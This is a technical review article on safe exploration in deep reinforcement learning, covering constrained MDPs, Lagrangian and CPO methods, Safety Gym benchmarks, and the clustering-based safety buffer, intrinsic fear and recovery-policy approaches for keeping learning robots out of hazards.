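# Unsupervised action planning and learned safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning

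## Why learning by trial and error is hazardous, and how safety is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing the results. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Most of the early successes, from the board game Go to robot control, came from training in simulators, where a crash does no damage. On a real machine, a crash can break the robot or injure someone nearby. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways to reduce these accidents while the agent is learning. One approach is to store the actions that previously got the agent out of danger and reuse them. Another is to teach the agent what is dangerous before anyone chooses its task.

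In a simple example, a small wheeled robot has to cross a floor to reach a marked spot, with several hazard zones in between. The state is the robot's situation at one moment, given by its position, its speed and its distance to each zone. An action is a command to the motors, such as "turn left" or "drive forward". After each action the agent, here the robot, receives a reward, a number that measures progress, such as one point for every metre closer to the spot. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward.

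At first the network's weights are random, so the robot moves more or less at random. It has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which researchers call exploration, and some of those actions take it into a hazard zone. This is hard to avoid, because an agent that has never entered a zone and has no other information about it cannot learn that the zone is bad.

The simplest fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every step in a hazard zone, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the better strategy. The workable range of penalties can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated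 four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. The robot violated the safety constraint heavily with a penalty coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

Most of the field therefore keeps two separate signals, a reward for progress and a cost for unsafe events, and sets a limit on the cost. The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

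$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d$$

π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost at time step t, and d is the limit, which a person chooses. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes events further in the future count for less. E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. For the floor-crossing robot, c could be 1 on each step inside a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere. Many experiments omit the discount and add up the cost over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish.

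The formula describes which policies are acceptable, but not how to find one or stay safe during the search. Two methods have become standard.

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but lets its size change during training. It maximises reward minus λ times the excess cost, where λ is the adjustable penalty, called the multiplier. After each round of experience the algorithm updates it:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

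J_C is the average total cost under the current policy and α is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25, α is 0.01, the multiplier λ starts at 0, and the untrained robot averages a cost of 85 per episode. Because λ grows in response to violations that have already happened, the robot trains with no penalty until the first update, which raises λ to only 0.6.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) used control engineering to analyse this lag. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it behaves like an integral controller, which is known for reacting late and then overshooting. In one run, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The researchers also point out that proofs of convergence for the method assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which implies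 that the agent goes through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

Achiam and colleagues tried starting with a high multiplier of 1,000 on a simple simulated robot, which kept the cost under the limit but could substantially reduce the reward. A penalty that works early in training may also become unsuitable as the robot grows more capable. In their circle task, a Lagrangian-type method kept the four-legged robot's cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost jumped.

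Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) as the alternative. At every update, CPO gathers experience with the current policy and estimates how small changes to it would affect reward and cost. It then computes the change that raises reward most while keeping the predicted cost under the limit. A second condition, the trust region, caps how far the policy's action probabilities can change in one update. If no step within the trust region satisfies the cost limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at lowering cost. It recalculates its penalty at each update, so it avoids the lag of a slowly growing multiplier.

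The predictions are approximate, however, and the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Achiam and colleagues proved that the cost after an update obeys

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, that one step of the new policy can cause. Take γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1 as an illustration. The permitted excess is then about 140, while an agent that paid a cost of 1 on every step forever would have a discounted total of only 100. With those values the bound rules out nothing. Actual overshoots can be far smaller (in two of the simpler tasks CPO tracked the limit almost exactly), but that is an experimental finding and no theorem secures it.

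Another reason early training is awkward for CPO is that an untrained policy may start above the limit, and the trust region lets it come down only in small steps. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) makes the related criticism that approximation errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that this recovery does not always work well.

### Safety Gym

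Researchers needed a common set of tasks to compare such methods. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, and *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes it in detail. It runs in a physics simulator and looks much like the floor-crossing example. Of its three robots, Point moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and must first learn to walk. Each robot can be given any of three tasks: Goal (reach a series of positions), Button (press whichever button is lit) and Push (move a box to a target).

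The clutter includes hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can enter but should not, as well as fragile objects called vases, fixed obstacles called pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. By default, each step with any unsafe contact has a cost of 1. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of clutter give 18 environments with constraints, and nine more have no clutter. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so memorising a route does not help.

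The robots carry an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a magnetometer and a speed sensor, and can also have joint sensors and a compass that points to the goal. They perceive their surroundings through a simulated lidar, which reports nearby objects by direction and has channels that each register only one kind of object. This makes the task easier, because the agent has to work out how to respond to hazards but does not have to identify them from raw images.

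Ray and colleagues ran each algorithm three times per environment with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. PPO and TRPO are widely used algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. The table gives results averaged over the 18 environments as fractions of what PPO scored without any constraint.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
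| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

This reversed the 2017 finding, in which CPO held the limit better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues suspect that the new tasks are harder and that CPO's approximation errors matter more in them. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 experiments had used to make CPO more cautious, though CPO had stayed nearly within its limit in those experiments even without it. The Lagrangian results may partly reflect poor task performance. With Doggo, the PPO version earned essentially none of the reward that an unconstrained agent earned, and a robot that hasn't learned its task has fewer chances to act unsafely.

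Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built Safety Gym's successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, at Peking University after a software component that Safety Gym relied on lost support in 2021. It keeps the three robots and adds a racing car and an "ant". It also has new tasks (running, circling, moving fast under a speed limit), settings with several agents, and versions in which the agent sees only camera images. A companion library contains 16 safe-learning algorithms.

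### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A robot can meet the safety limit by the end of training and still have caused a great deal of damage along the way, so safety during training and the safety of the finished agent need separate measurements. To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps over the whole of training. They concede that this average can hide large swings, and that a very long run can obscure a bad beginning. Even a good cost rate may involve many accidents. A cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps is a rate of 0.025, which comes to 250,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million training steps that Point and Car received.

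Recent measurements show that standard methods often exceed the safety limit during training. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of training that violated the limit on two driving tasks. With the ordinary Lagrangian update, it ranged from 55% to 81%, depending on the algorithm and the task. Their own update, which tightens the limit gradually while estimating disturbances, lowered the share in every case, but only to 29% at best. *SteinGate* (2026), which tests a different new method, reports that Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO stayed above the limit for long periods, and that CPO stayed close to or above it.

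Part of the explanation is how algorithms use experience. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO and TRPO, learn only from what the current policy has just done and discard those data after the update. Off-policy algorithms keep old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times. Ray and colleagues argue that standard methods without a replay buffer have a basic limitation, because "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". But a replay buffer alone does not solve the problem. The two off-policy algorithms that Zhang and colleagues tested with the ordinary Lagrangian update violated the limit for 66% to 81% of training, no better than the on-policy ones.

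### What an average leaves open

The CMDP limit applies to the average cost, so it still allows violations. If a robot runs 40 episodes of 1,000 steps, never touches a hazard in 39 of them, and spends all of the last one in a hazard, its average cost is exactly 25 and it has met its limit. That may be acceptable if the only harm is scuffed paintwork, but not if the robot is working near a staircase.

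Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a stricter condition: the probability that the agent ever violates the safety rule must stay below a chosen ε. They enforce it by overriding any action that looks too risky with one from a backup policy. Each step gets a share of the total risk budget, so with ε = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, an equal share is a 1 in 20,000 chance of violation per step. The guarantee holds from the start of training if the agent knows exactly how its environment behaves. If it has to estimate the risk from data, the guarantee depends on the estimate, and it is hard for a neural network to estimate such small risks accurately.

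*Learning When to Act* (2026) compared a penalty with an override in controllers trained to choose how long to wait between control actions. One kind of controller replaced the action whenever a check predicted a violation, so it had no hard violations by construction. The other kind received only a Lagrangian penalty. On a simulated quadrotor, its best version had a hard-violation rate of 35%, and its final version 59%. A middle course is to constrain each state separately, with its own multiplier, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training this way stably as an open challenge.

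An override needs some way to tell a risky action from a safe one before the agent takes it. That is the job of a safety critic, a network that estimates the future cost or the probability of failure after a given action in a given state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define theirs as

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

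Here I(s) is 1 if the state s is a failure, such as a fall or a dropped object, and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. So the value is 1 at a failure, and everywhere else it is the average value one step later, multiplied by the discount γ_safe. The agent can then reject any action whose value exceeds a threshold.

Discounting makes the critic's value easier to learn but harder to interpret. With γ_safe = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in two steps gives a value of 0.81. An equally certain crash 20 steps away gives 0.12, which might pass the threshold even though the robot can no longer avoid crashing. Other studies train the critic to predict total future cost instead of a probability of failure, so a threshold from one study means little in another. Either kind of critic needs examples of failure to learn from, so someone has to decide where those failures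 may happen.

### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) uses "unsupervised" to describe clustering, not a robot left unattended. The agent stores actions that took it out of danger, and the k-means algorithm sorts the stored cases into groups of similar situations without anyone labelling them.

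In a second use, "unsupervised" means exploring without a task reward. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, call this reward-free training. The agent does not know its eventual task, but it receives costs, so it can learn what to avoid. The third use is skill discovery, in which a single policy learns several distinct behaviours without a task reward, such as moving in different directions, and an input code selects among them. A method may be unsupervised in any of these ways and still rely on a person to define which events count as unsafe.

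### Measuring what carries over

It is useful to compare an agent that learns about danger on a source task before moving to a target task with one that starts the target task from scratch. Yang and colleagues proposed two measures for this comparison in their work on a "safe guide" that learns to explore before the task is known. The safety jump-start is how much closer the prepared agent is to the cost limit during the first episodes. The difference in time to safety is how many fewer steps it needs before its expected cost falls below the limit.

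Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode. An agent learning from scratch begins with a cost of 85 and gets under the limit after 2 million steps. A prepared agent begins at 40 and gets under the limit after 500,000 steps. The safety jump-start is 45, and the prepared agent reaches safety 1.5 million steps sooner. If it had begun at 10, already within the limit, the jump-start would be 60, because only the drop from 85 to 25 counts, and it would have saved the full 2 million steps.

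Both measures cover only the period after the target task begins, so they exclude violations on the source task. In the work of Yang and colleagues, the source task is a simulator or laboratory where unsafe actions are allowed. A large jump-start is therefore good evidence of safer learning on the target task, but the accidents may have happened earlier, in a setting where they mattered less.

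## Reusing stored recovery actions found by clustering

An agent can also learn about danger during the target task itself, without training on a source task first. In May 2022, Hsu and colleagues presented a clustering method for this, called unsupervised action planning, at the robotics conference ICRA. The agent repeats its own earlier recovery actions in similar situations. The researchers motivate the method by comparing the agent to a person in danger who tries to remember how they got out of the last dangerous situation.

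The method is an add-on for on-policy algorithms such as PPO and TRPO. On their own, these algorithms keep no record of an early narrow escape beyond its small effect on the policy. The method's memory, called the safety buffer, stores such escapes throughout training.

### How the algorithm works

The method needs a graded cost instead of Safety Gym's usual 0 or 1. A cost of 0 still means safe and 1 means failure, but values in between mean failure is getting closer. For a wheeled robot, the cost can rise as the lidar shows an obstacle coming nearer. For an arm that pushes a block, it can rise as the block tilts. A state counts as dangerous when its cost is 0.5 or more. Hsu and colleagues treat the intermediate values only as warnings. They try to reduce the number of failures and, unlike in a CMDP, set no limit on total cost.

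The method also needs features, a short description of the situation that omits anything irrelevant to safety. The researchers choose these features by hand from the sensor readings.

Training begins with a small number of epochs of ordinary learning (an epoch is a batch of experience followed by a policy update). After that, each step runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. If the current cost is below 0.5, the agent carries out the action.
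3. If the cost is 0.5 or more, the algorithm finds the cluster of stored cases that best matches the current features and collects the actions in it.
4. If the proposed action is among them, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the algorithm overrides it with the action in the cluster that earned the highest reward.
5. If the cost was at least 0.5 before the action and is below 0.5 after it, the algorithm adds a new case to the buffer, made up of the features, the action and the reward for that one step.

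At the end of every episode, k-means regroups the whole buffer. It assigns each case to the nearest of k cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Hsu and colleagues use about √N clusters, where N is the number of stored cases. At the end of the epoch, PPO or TRPO updates the policy as usual, but the update now includes actions the policy did not choose. This is a source of bias that *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove.

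### An example with 900 recoveries

Suppose the floor-crossing robot has stored 900 recoveries. The square root of 900 is 30, so k-means sorts them into 30 clusters with an average of 30 cases each. One cluster holds 31 cases in which a hazard was close by on the front left. In 19 of them the robot turned right and earned a reward of up to 0.3. In the other 12 it reversed and earned −0.1 at best, because it moved away from its goal.

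The robot now approaches a hazard on its front left, and the cost rises to 0.7. The algorithm compares the current features with the 30 cluster centres, picks this cluster and reads its 31 cases. This takes 61 look-ups, compared with 900 for searching the whole buffer. The robot carries out the policy's proposed action if that action has worked before in this cluster. It therefore reverses if the policy proposes reversing, even though turning right has earned more. If the policy proposes driving forward, which is not in the cluster, the robot turns right instead. If the cost then drops below 0.5, the algorithm adds a 901st case to the buffer.

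The choice changes if the cluster also contains one lucky escape from early in training, in which the robot drove straight across the edge of a danger zone, came out on the far side and earned 0.9 for its progress. Driving forward then passes the test in that cluster and replaces every proposal that fails it. The 31 more cautious escapes have no influence on the choice. The robot may have hit a hazard many times by driving forward in this situation, but the buffer has no record of that because it stores only successes.

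The example assumes a few discrete actions. A policy with continuous actions outputs numbers such as a steering value of 0.3127, and will almost never produce the same number twice. Hsu and colleagues therefore divide the range of actions into a grid and treat two actions in the same cell as equal. With intervals of 0.2, steering values of 0.31 and 0.38 would match. But the number of cells grows quickly as actions include more numbers. If an action has seven numbers, each divided into five intervals, there are 78,125 possible cells, and a cluster of 30 cases can cover at most 30 of them. Unless the policy already favours one of those cells, the algorithm will replace nearly every action the policy proposes in danger. Hsu and colleagues do not report how fine their grid was.

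### Results on six tasks

Three of the test tasks are modified Safety Gym environments with discrete actions. In Goal Navigation, the robot has to reach a position among fixed hazards. In Push Navigation, it has to push a box to a position, also among fixed hazards. In Survival Navigation, it has to avoid moving hazards. The features are a grid map of the robot's surroundings.

The other three tasks have continuous actions. In Fetch Push, a simulated arm pushes an upright block to a target without toppling it. In Pen Manipulation, a robot hand turns a pen to a target pose without dropping it. The features for both tasks include the object's vertical position and velocity. Egg Manipulation replaces the pen with an egg, which counts as crushed if any contact force exceeds 20 newtons. The features for this task are force readings.

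Hsu and colleagues added the buffer to PPO, TRPO, and PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. They compared these versions against the same algorithms without a buffer, CPO, and an older method called intrinsic fear. The learning curves are averages over three seeds. The table shows each algorithm's total failures during training as a fraction of the highest total on that task.

| Algorithm | Goal | Push | Survival | Fetch Push | Pen | Egg |
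|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PPO + buffer | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| TRPO | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| TRPO + buffer | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| PPO-Lagrangian + buffer | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
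| CPO | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Intrinsic fear | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The original table labels the "PPO + buffer" results "PPO+Lag (Ours)". This appears to be a mistake, because the text lists PPO with the buffer as one of the three new versions, and no other column could hold its results.

The buffer most clearly helped algorithms that had no other protection. Adding it to plain PPO or TRPO cut failures on every task, by 44% to 95%. Its effect on PPO-Lagrangian was much less consistent. Failures fell from 0.70 to 0.29 in Goal Navigation but stayed at 0.41 in the pen task, and in Survival Navigation the combination did worse than the buffer without the penalty (0.12 against 0.05).

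A version with the buffer had the fewest failures on three of the six tasks (Survival Navigation, Fetch Push and Egg Manipulation), and older methods had the fewest on the other three. Intrinsic fear had the fewest in Goal Navigation and Push Navigation. CPO had the fewest on the pen task, with 0.36, compared with 0.41 to 0.56 for the three buffer versions. However, intrinsic fear also earned the lowest reward in Goal Navigation, and CPO earned the lowest on the pen task. PPO with the buffer earned more than PPO-Lagrangian on all six tasks. The argument for the buffer therefore depends on its balance between reward and failures, and on how consistent that balance was across tasks.

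Small differences in the table, such as 0.12 against 0.15 on the egg task, could easily be chance, because there were three seeds and no measure of spread is given. The scores are also relative, so they don't show how often the agents failed. In a separate experiment, PPO with the buffer had a failure rate of 0.45 in Goal Navigation, 0.31 in both of the other navigation tasks, 0.25 with the egg, 0.21 with the pen and 0.10 in Fetch Push. Hsu and colleagues do not define the rate precisely, but if it is the share of episodes that end in failure, the robot still failed in almost half of its attempts at Goal Navigation.

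### Intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues introduced the method that beat the buffer on two tasks in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). They designed it to stop agents from forgetting about danger. They worked with deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the total future reward of each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. Once a DQN has learned to avoid crashing, it adds no new crashes to its replay buffer. The old ones drop out, and eventually nothing in its training data shows that crashing is bad.

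Adventure Seeker is a very simple game built to demonstrate this. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it steps off the edge. The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. With more training, it collapsed into always walking uphill, and it kept dying periodically.

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the states that came just before it go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of both and never loses its old examples of danger. The DQN then learns towards a lower target (written here without the discount):

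$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda\,F(s')$$

Q is the estimated future reward, s′ is the next state, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. All the agents trained this way on Adventure Seeker stopped dying within 14 runs.

Intrinsic fear needs less prior knowledge than the safety buffer. It requires someone to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, but not to grade the danger beforehand. However, it never blocks an action. It applies a penalty to the values the agent learns from, so the agent must go through some catastrophes before the penalty has any effect.

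The fear radius matters a great deal. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some early runs with a short radius went badly because the model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover, so Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20. The penalty doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than the ordinary DQN but died about as often.

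Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the penalty can lower the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states with probability at most ε, then learning with a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. If the best policy has to pass close to hazards 40% of the time, the possible loss rises to 0.2.

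That may be what happened in Goal Navigation, where a direct route can run close to hazards. Hsu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that intrinsic fear makes the agent too careful because it counts every state shortly before a failure as dangerous, including states from which the agent could have escaped. They also ran intrinsic fear on a DQN, and on a related algorithm called DDPG for the continuous tasks, while their own versions used PPO and TRPO, so some of the difference in the results may come from the learning algorithm and not from the safety mechanism.

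### How many clusters, and how large a danger zone

Hsu and colleagues checked whether clustering makes the agent less safe than a brute-force search of the buffer. They used PPO with the buffer and varied the number of clusters. The table shows failure rates for four settings, which would give about 2, 10, 30 and 231 clusters for a buffer of 900 cases.

| Task | Brute force | N^(1/10) | N^(1/3) | N^(1/2) | N^(8/10) |
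|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Navigation | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Push Navigation | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Survival Navigation | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Fetch Push | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Pen Manipulation | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Egg Manipulation | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

With √N clusters, the failure rate was lower than with brute force on four tasks and at most 0.02 higher on the other two. Clustering therefore seems to save time without reducing safety. Using very few clusters gave the highest failure rate on every task except Fetch Push. This is probably because a cluster of 450 cases mixes very different situations, so the action with the highest reward may come from one that hardly resembles the current situation. It is unclear why Fetch Push was an exception. The √N setting had the lowest failure rate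 on only three of the six tasks, so it is a sensible default but not always the best choice.

Hsu and colleagues also varied the size of the danger zone. They kept the threshold at 0.5 and changed the physical condition at which the cost reaches it. This condition is the radius of a circle around each hazard in the navigation tasks, a height for the block and the pen, and a margin below the crushing force for the egg, so a margin of 1 newton means danger above 19 newtons. Larger zones led to fewer failures on most tasks, presumably because the agent had more time to react, though the researchers warn that a very large zone can make it too cautious. Fetch Push was again the exception. With a large zone, the threshold no longer identified the moments when the block began to tip.

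### An empty buffer and distant matches

The buffer is empty when training starts, so it gives no protection when the policy is at its worst. The opening epochs of ordinary learning do not fill it, because the published algorithm stores recoveries in a later step. Matches can still be poor once the buffer holds a few recoveries, because k-means assigns every state to some cluster, however badly it fits. With four stored recoveries there are two clusters, and k-means assigns every dangerous situation the robot meets to one of them.

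The published algorithm also has a loop that could keep the buffer from improving. Once the clusters exist, an agent in danger carries out only actions already in the buffer, either because its own proposal matched one or because an override supplied one. After that, the only new recoveries that can enter the buffer are small variations within a grid cell. If the first recoveries do not include reversing, the robot will never learn that reversing works. The first episodes may well cover most actions when there are only a few discrete ones, but the restriction is more serious for a robot hand. Hsu and colleagues do not discuss this, and their code may handle it differently.

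*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) had offered a solution to both the empty memory and the distant match several years earlier. Its agent stores cases and repeats the action of the nearest one, but only if that case lies within a set distance. Any state further away counts as unknown, and a safe but mediocre baseline controller takes over until the agent returns to a known state. The same controller fills the memory before the agent starts to explore. García and Fernández tested the method on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and a business simulation.

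They also found that storing every case does not work. A hundred helicopter episodes produced 600,000 cases, and the policy built from them still kept crashing. Their final method adds a case only when the state is unknown, and deletes the least-used cases when the memory is full. Its main drawback is that it has to be given a controller that is already safe.

Human demonstrations can also provide some protection from the start of training. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training real robots, trains a recovery policy offline on recordings of people steering the robot by remote control from near-failures back to low-risk states. This policy is ready before the robot begins to learn by trial and error.

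### Learning from failures as well as escapes

The lucky escape in the example is harmful because the algorithm ranks actions by reward and doesn't record failures. It could instead have ranked them by how much they reduced the cost, which it observes after every action, or by how often each had worked.

Miao took the opposite approach in *Learning From Failures* (2026) and built a memory of failures. When an episode ends early in a fall or a collision, the algorithm stores its last few steps together with the reward that followed each one. A network learns to turn states and actions into short codes in which similar risks lie close together, so nobody has to choose features by hand. It also learns to predict risk, treating a low remaining reward as a sign of high risk. At each step the policy proposes several candidate actions, usually 5 or 10. The algorithm retrieves the worst failures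 from similar states and gives each candidate i a score:

$$S_i = D_i - \lambda_{\text{risk}}\,\rho_i$$

D is the candidate's distance from those past failures, ρ is its predicted risk, and λ_risk sets the balance between them. The agent takes the candidate with the highest score. The method needs no graded cost either, because an episode ending early is enough to mark a failure.

Miao tested the method on four simulated walking and hopping robots with three learning algorithms, and reports that the algorithms needed about a third less experience on average to reach the same performance. Miao does not count falls, but episode length limits how many there could have been. In one stretch of 100,000 steps with a simulated humanoid, the average episode lasted 829 steps with the failure memory and 431 without it. That is about 120 episodes instead of 230, and since a fall ends an episode, there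 were at most that many falls. A distance cut-off mattered here too. When Miao set it very wide, the agent became overcautious and its best reward dropped.

*XMind* (2026), a driving system based on a large language model, works backwards from a collision to the latest step at which some action would still have avoided the crash. It stores that step only if other actions there were dangerous. Each stored case thus contains both good and bad choices for the same situation, while the safety buffer contains only good ones.

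### Recoveries longer than one step

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a single action may not be enough to recover in complex situations, and they propose storing short sequences as future work. The storing rule makes this limitation worse because it saves an action only if that one step brings the cost from 0.5 or more to below 0.5. If a robot needs five steps to back out of a corner, only the fifth goes into the buffer, along with the features of a state that was already close to safety. If the robot ends up deep in the corner again, the best match is a case from near the way out.

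One alternative is to predict the whole recovery before acting. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues start with a simple backup policy, such as braking to a halt. Before each action, a simulation checks whether the backup policy could still bring the agent to safety afterwards. If it could not, a planner searches for a sequence of several actions that leaves the backup policy able to reach safety after every step. This planner also ranks plans by reward, but only those that pass the safety check. It might steer around an obstacle where the backup policy would only stop in front of it. After training, the safety mechanism intervened 76% less often than in an earlier version that always used the backup policy to intervene, and rewards were 29% higher. The method assumes that the simulation predicts exactly what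 each action will do.

Goodall relaxes that assumption in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026). The agent learns to predict its environment from experience, with a margin of error on each prediction. It takes an action only if the backup controller would very probably return it to a safe region within a fixed number of steps. Unlike the safety buffer, this method still needs the controller and the safe region to be provided in advance.

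Of the later systems, *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the original idea of a memory. It helps a real robot arm that learns under human supervision. Each stored case links a moment when the robot needed help to a better state that it reached later in the same attempt. When the robot gets stuck, the system retrieves the case that looks most similar and sets the better state from that case as a goal. A separate policy then works towards the goal over several steps. Because the memory supplies a goal, the robot doesn't have to copy old movements that may no longer fit.

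On five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, people had control for 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under the standard method, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. When Deng and colleagues removed the stored goals in a test on two of the tasks, success fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of about four trials at 20 trials per task. The system steps in when the robot stops making progress, whether or not anything is about to break, so they were not measuring danger.

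### Reuse on another task

In each of the six experiments by Hsu and colleagues, the agent filled its buffer and used it on the same task. The results are evidence about safety during training on one task, but they do not show whether the stored recoveries would help on a different one.

Part of a stored case should still apply when the goal moves. A hazard on the front left is dangerous wherever the goal is, and turning right still avoids it. But if the goal moves to the other side of the room, the escapes with the highest stored rewards now lead away from it. The algorithm would keep choosing them until new cases happened to earn more, because stored rewards never expire.

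If the environment changes, the stored actions themselves could become wrong. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that new sensors, policies, traffic rules or operating conditions can invalidate earlier experience, so a safety memory should be able to recheck old cases, give them less weight or forget them. The safety buffer can do none of these and keeps every recovery at full weight. Deng and colleagues attach the task instruction to each stored case, which at least records the task it came from. They tested their system with one type of robot at a table and expect that using it across many tasks will require a richer memory.

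## Separate policies trained to recover from danger

The safety buffer can only repeat actions that have already worked. A recovery policy is a neural network, so it can produce actions for situations the agent has never met, and it can keep choosing actions until the agent is out of danger. The agent follows a separate task policy to earn reward and switches to the recovery policy when danger is close.

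### Recovery RL

In the best-known version of this design, the agent learns about danger from recordings before it starts on its task. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, collect examples of violations under controlled conditions. In an early draft, Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of gently tipping over a glass, so that the robot does not have to learn the same lesson by knocking it off the table. The algorithm uses the recordings to train a safety critic, of the kind that Srinivasan and colleagues defined, and a recovery policy that looks for the actions with the lowest estimated risk. The task policy then begins to learn, under this rule:

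$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\\[2pt] a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here a^task is the task policy's proposed action, a^rec is the recovery policy's action, Q_risk is the critic's estimate of the discounted probability of a future violation, and ε_risk is the threshold.

Suppose the floor-crossing robot uses the settings from one of the navigation tasks, a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. It is close to a hazard, and its task policy proposes driving forward. If the average risk one step later is 0.6, the proposal has a risk of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is above the threshold, so the recovery policy takes over and reverses. If the task policy had instead proposed a left turn, with an average risk of 0.35 one step later, the proposal's risk would have been 0.28 and the robot would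 have turned left. The rule doesn't check the recovery action, so the recovery policy acts even if every available action is dangerous.

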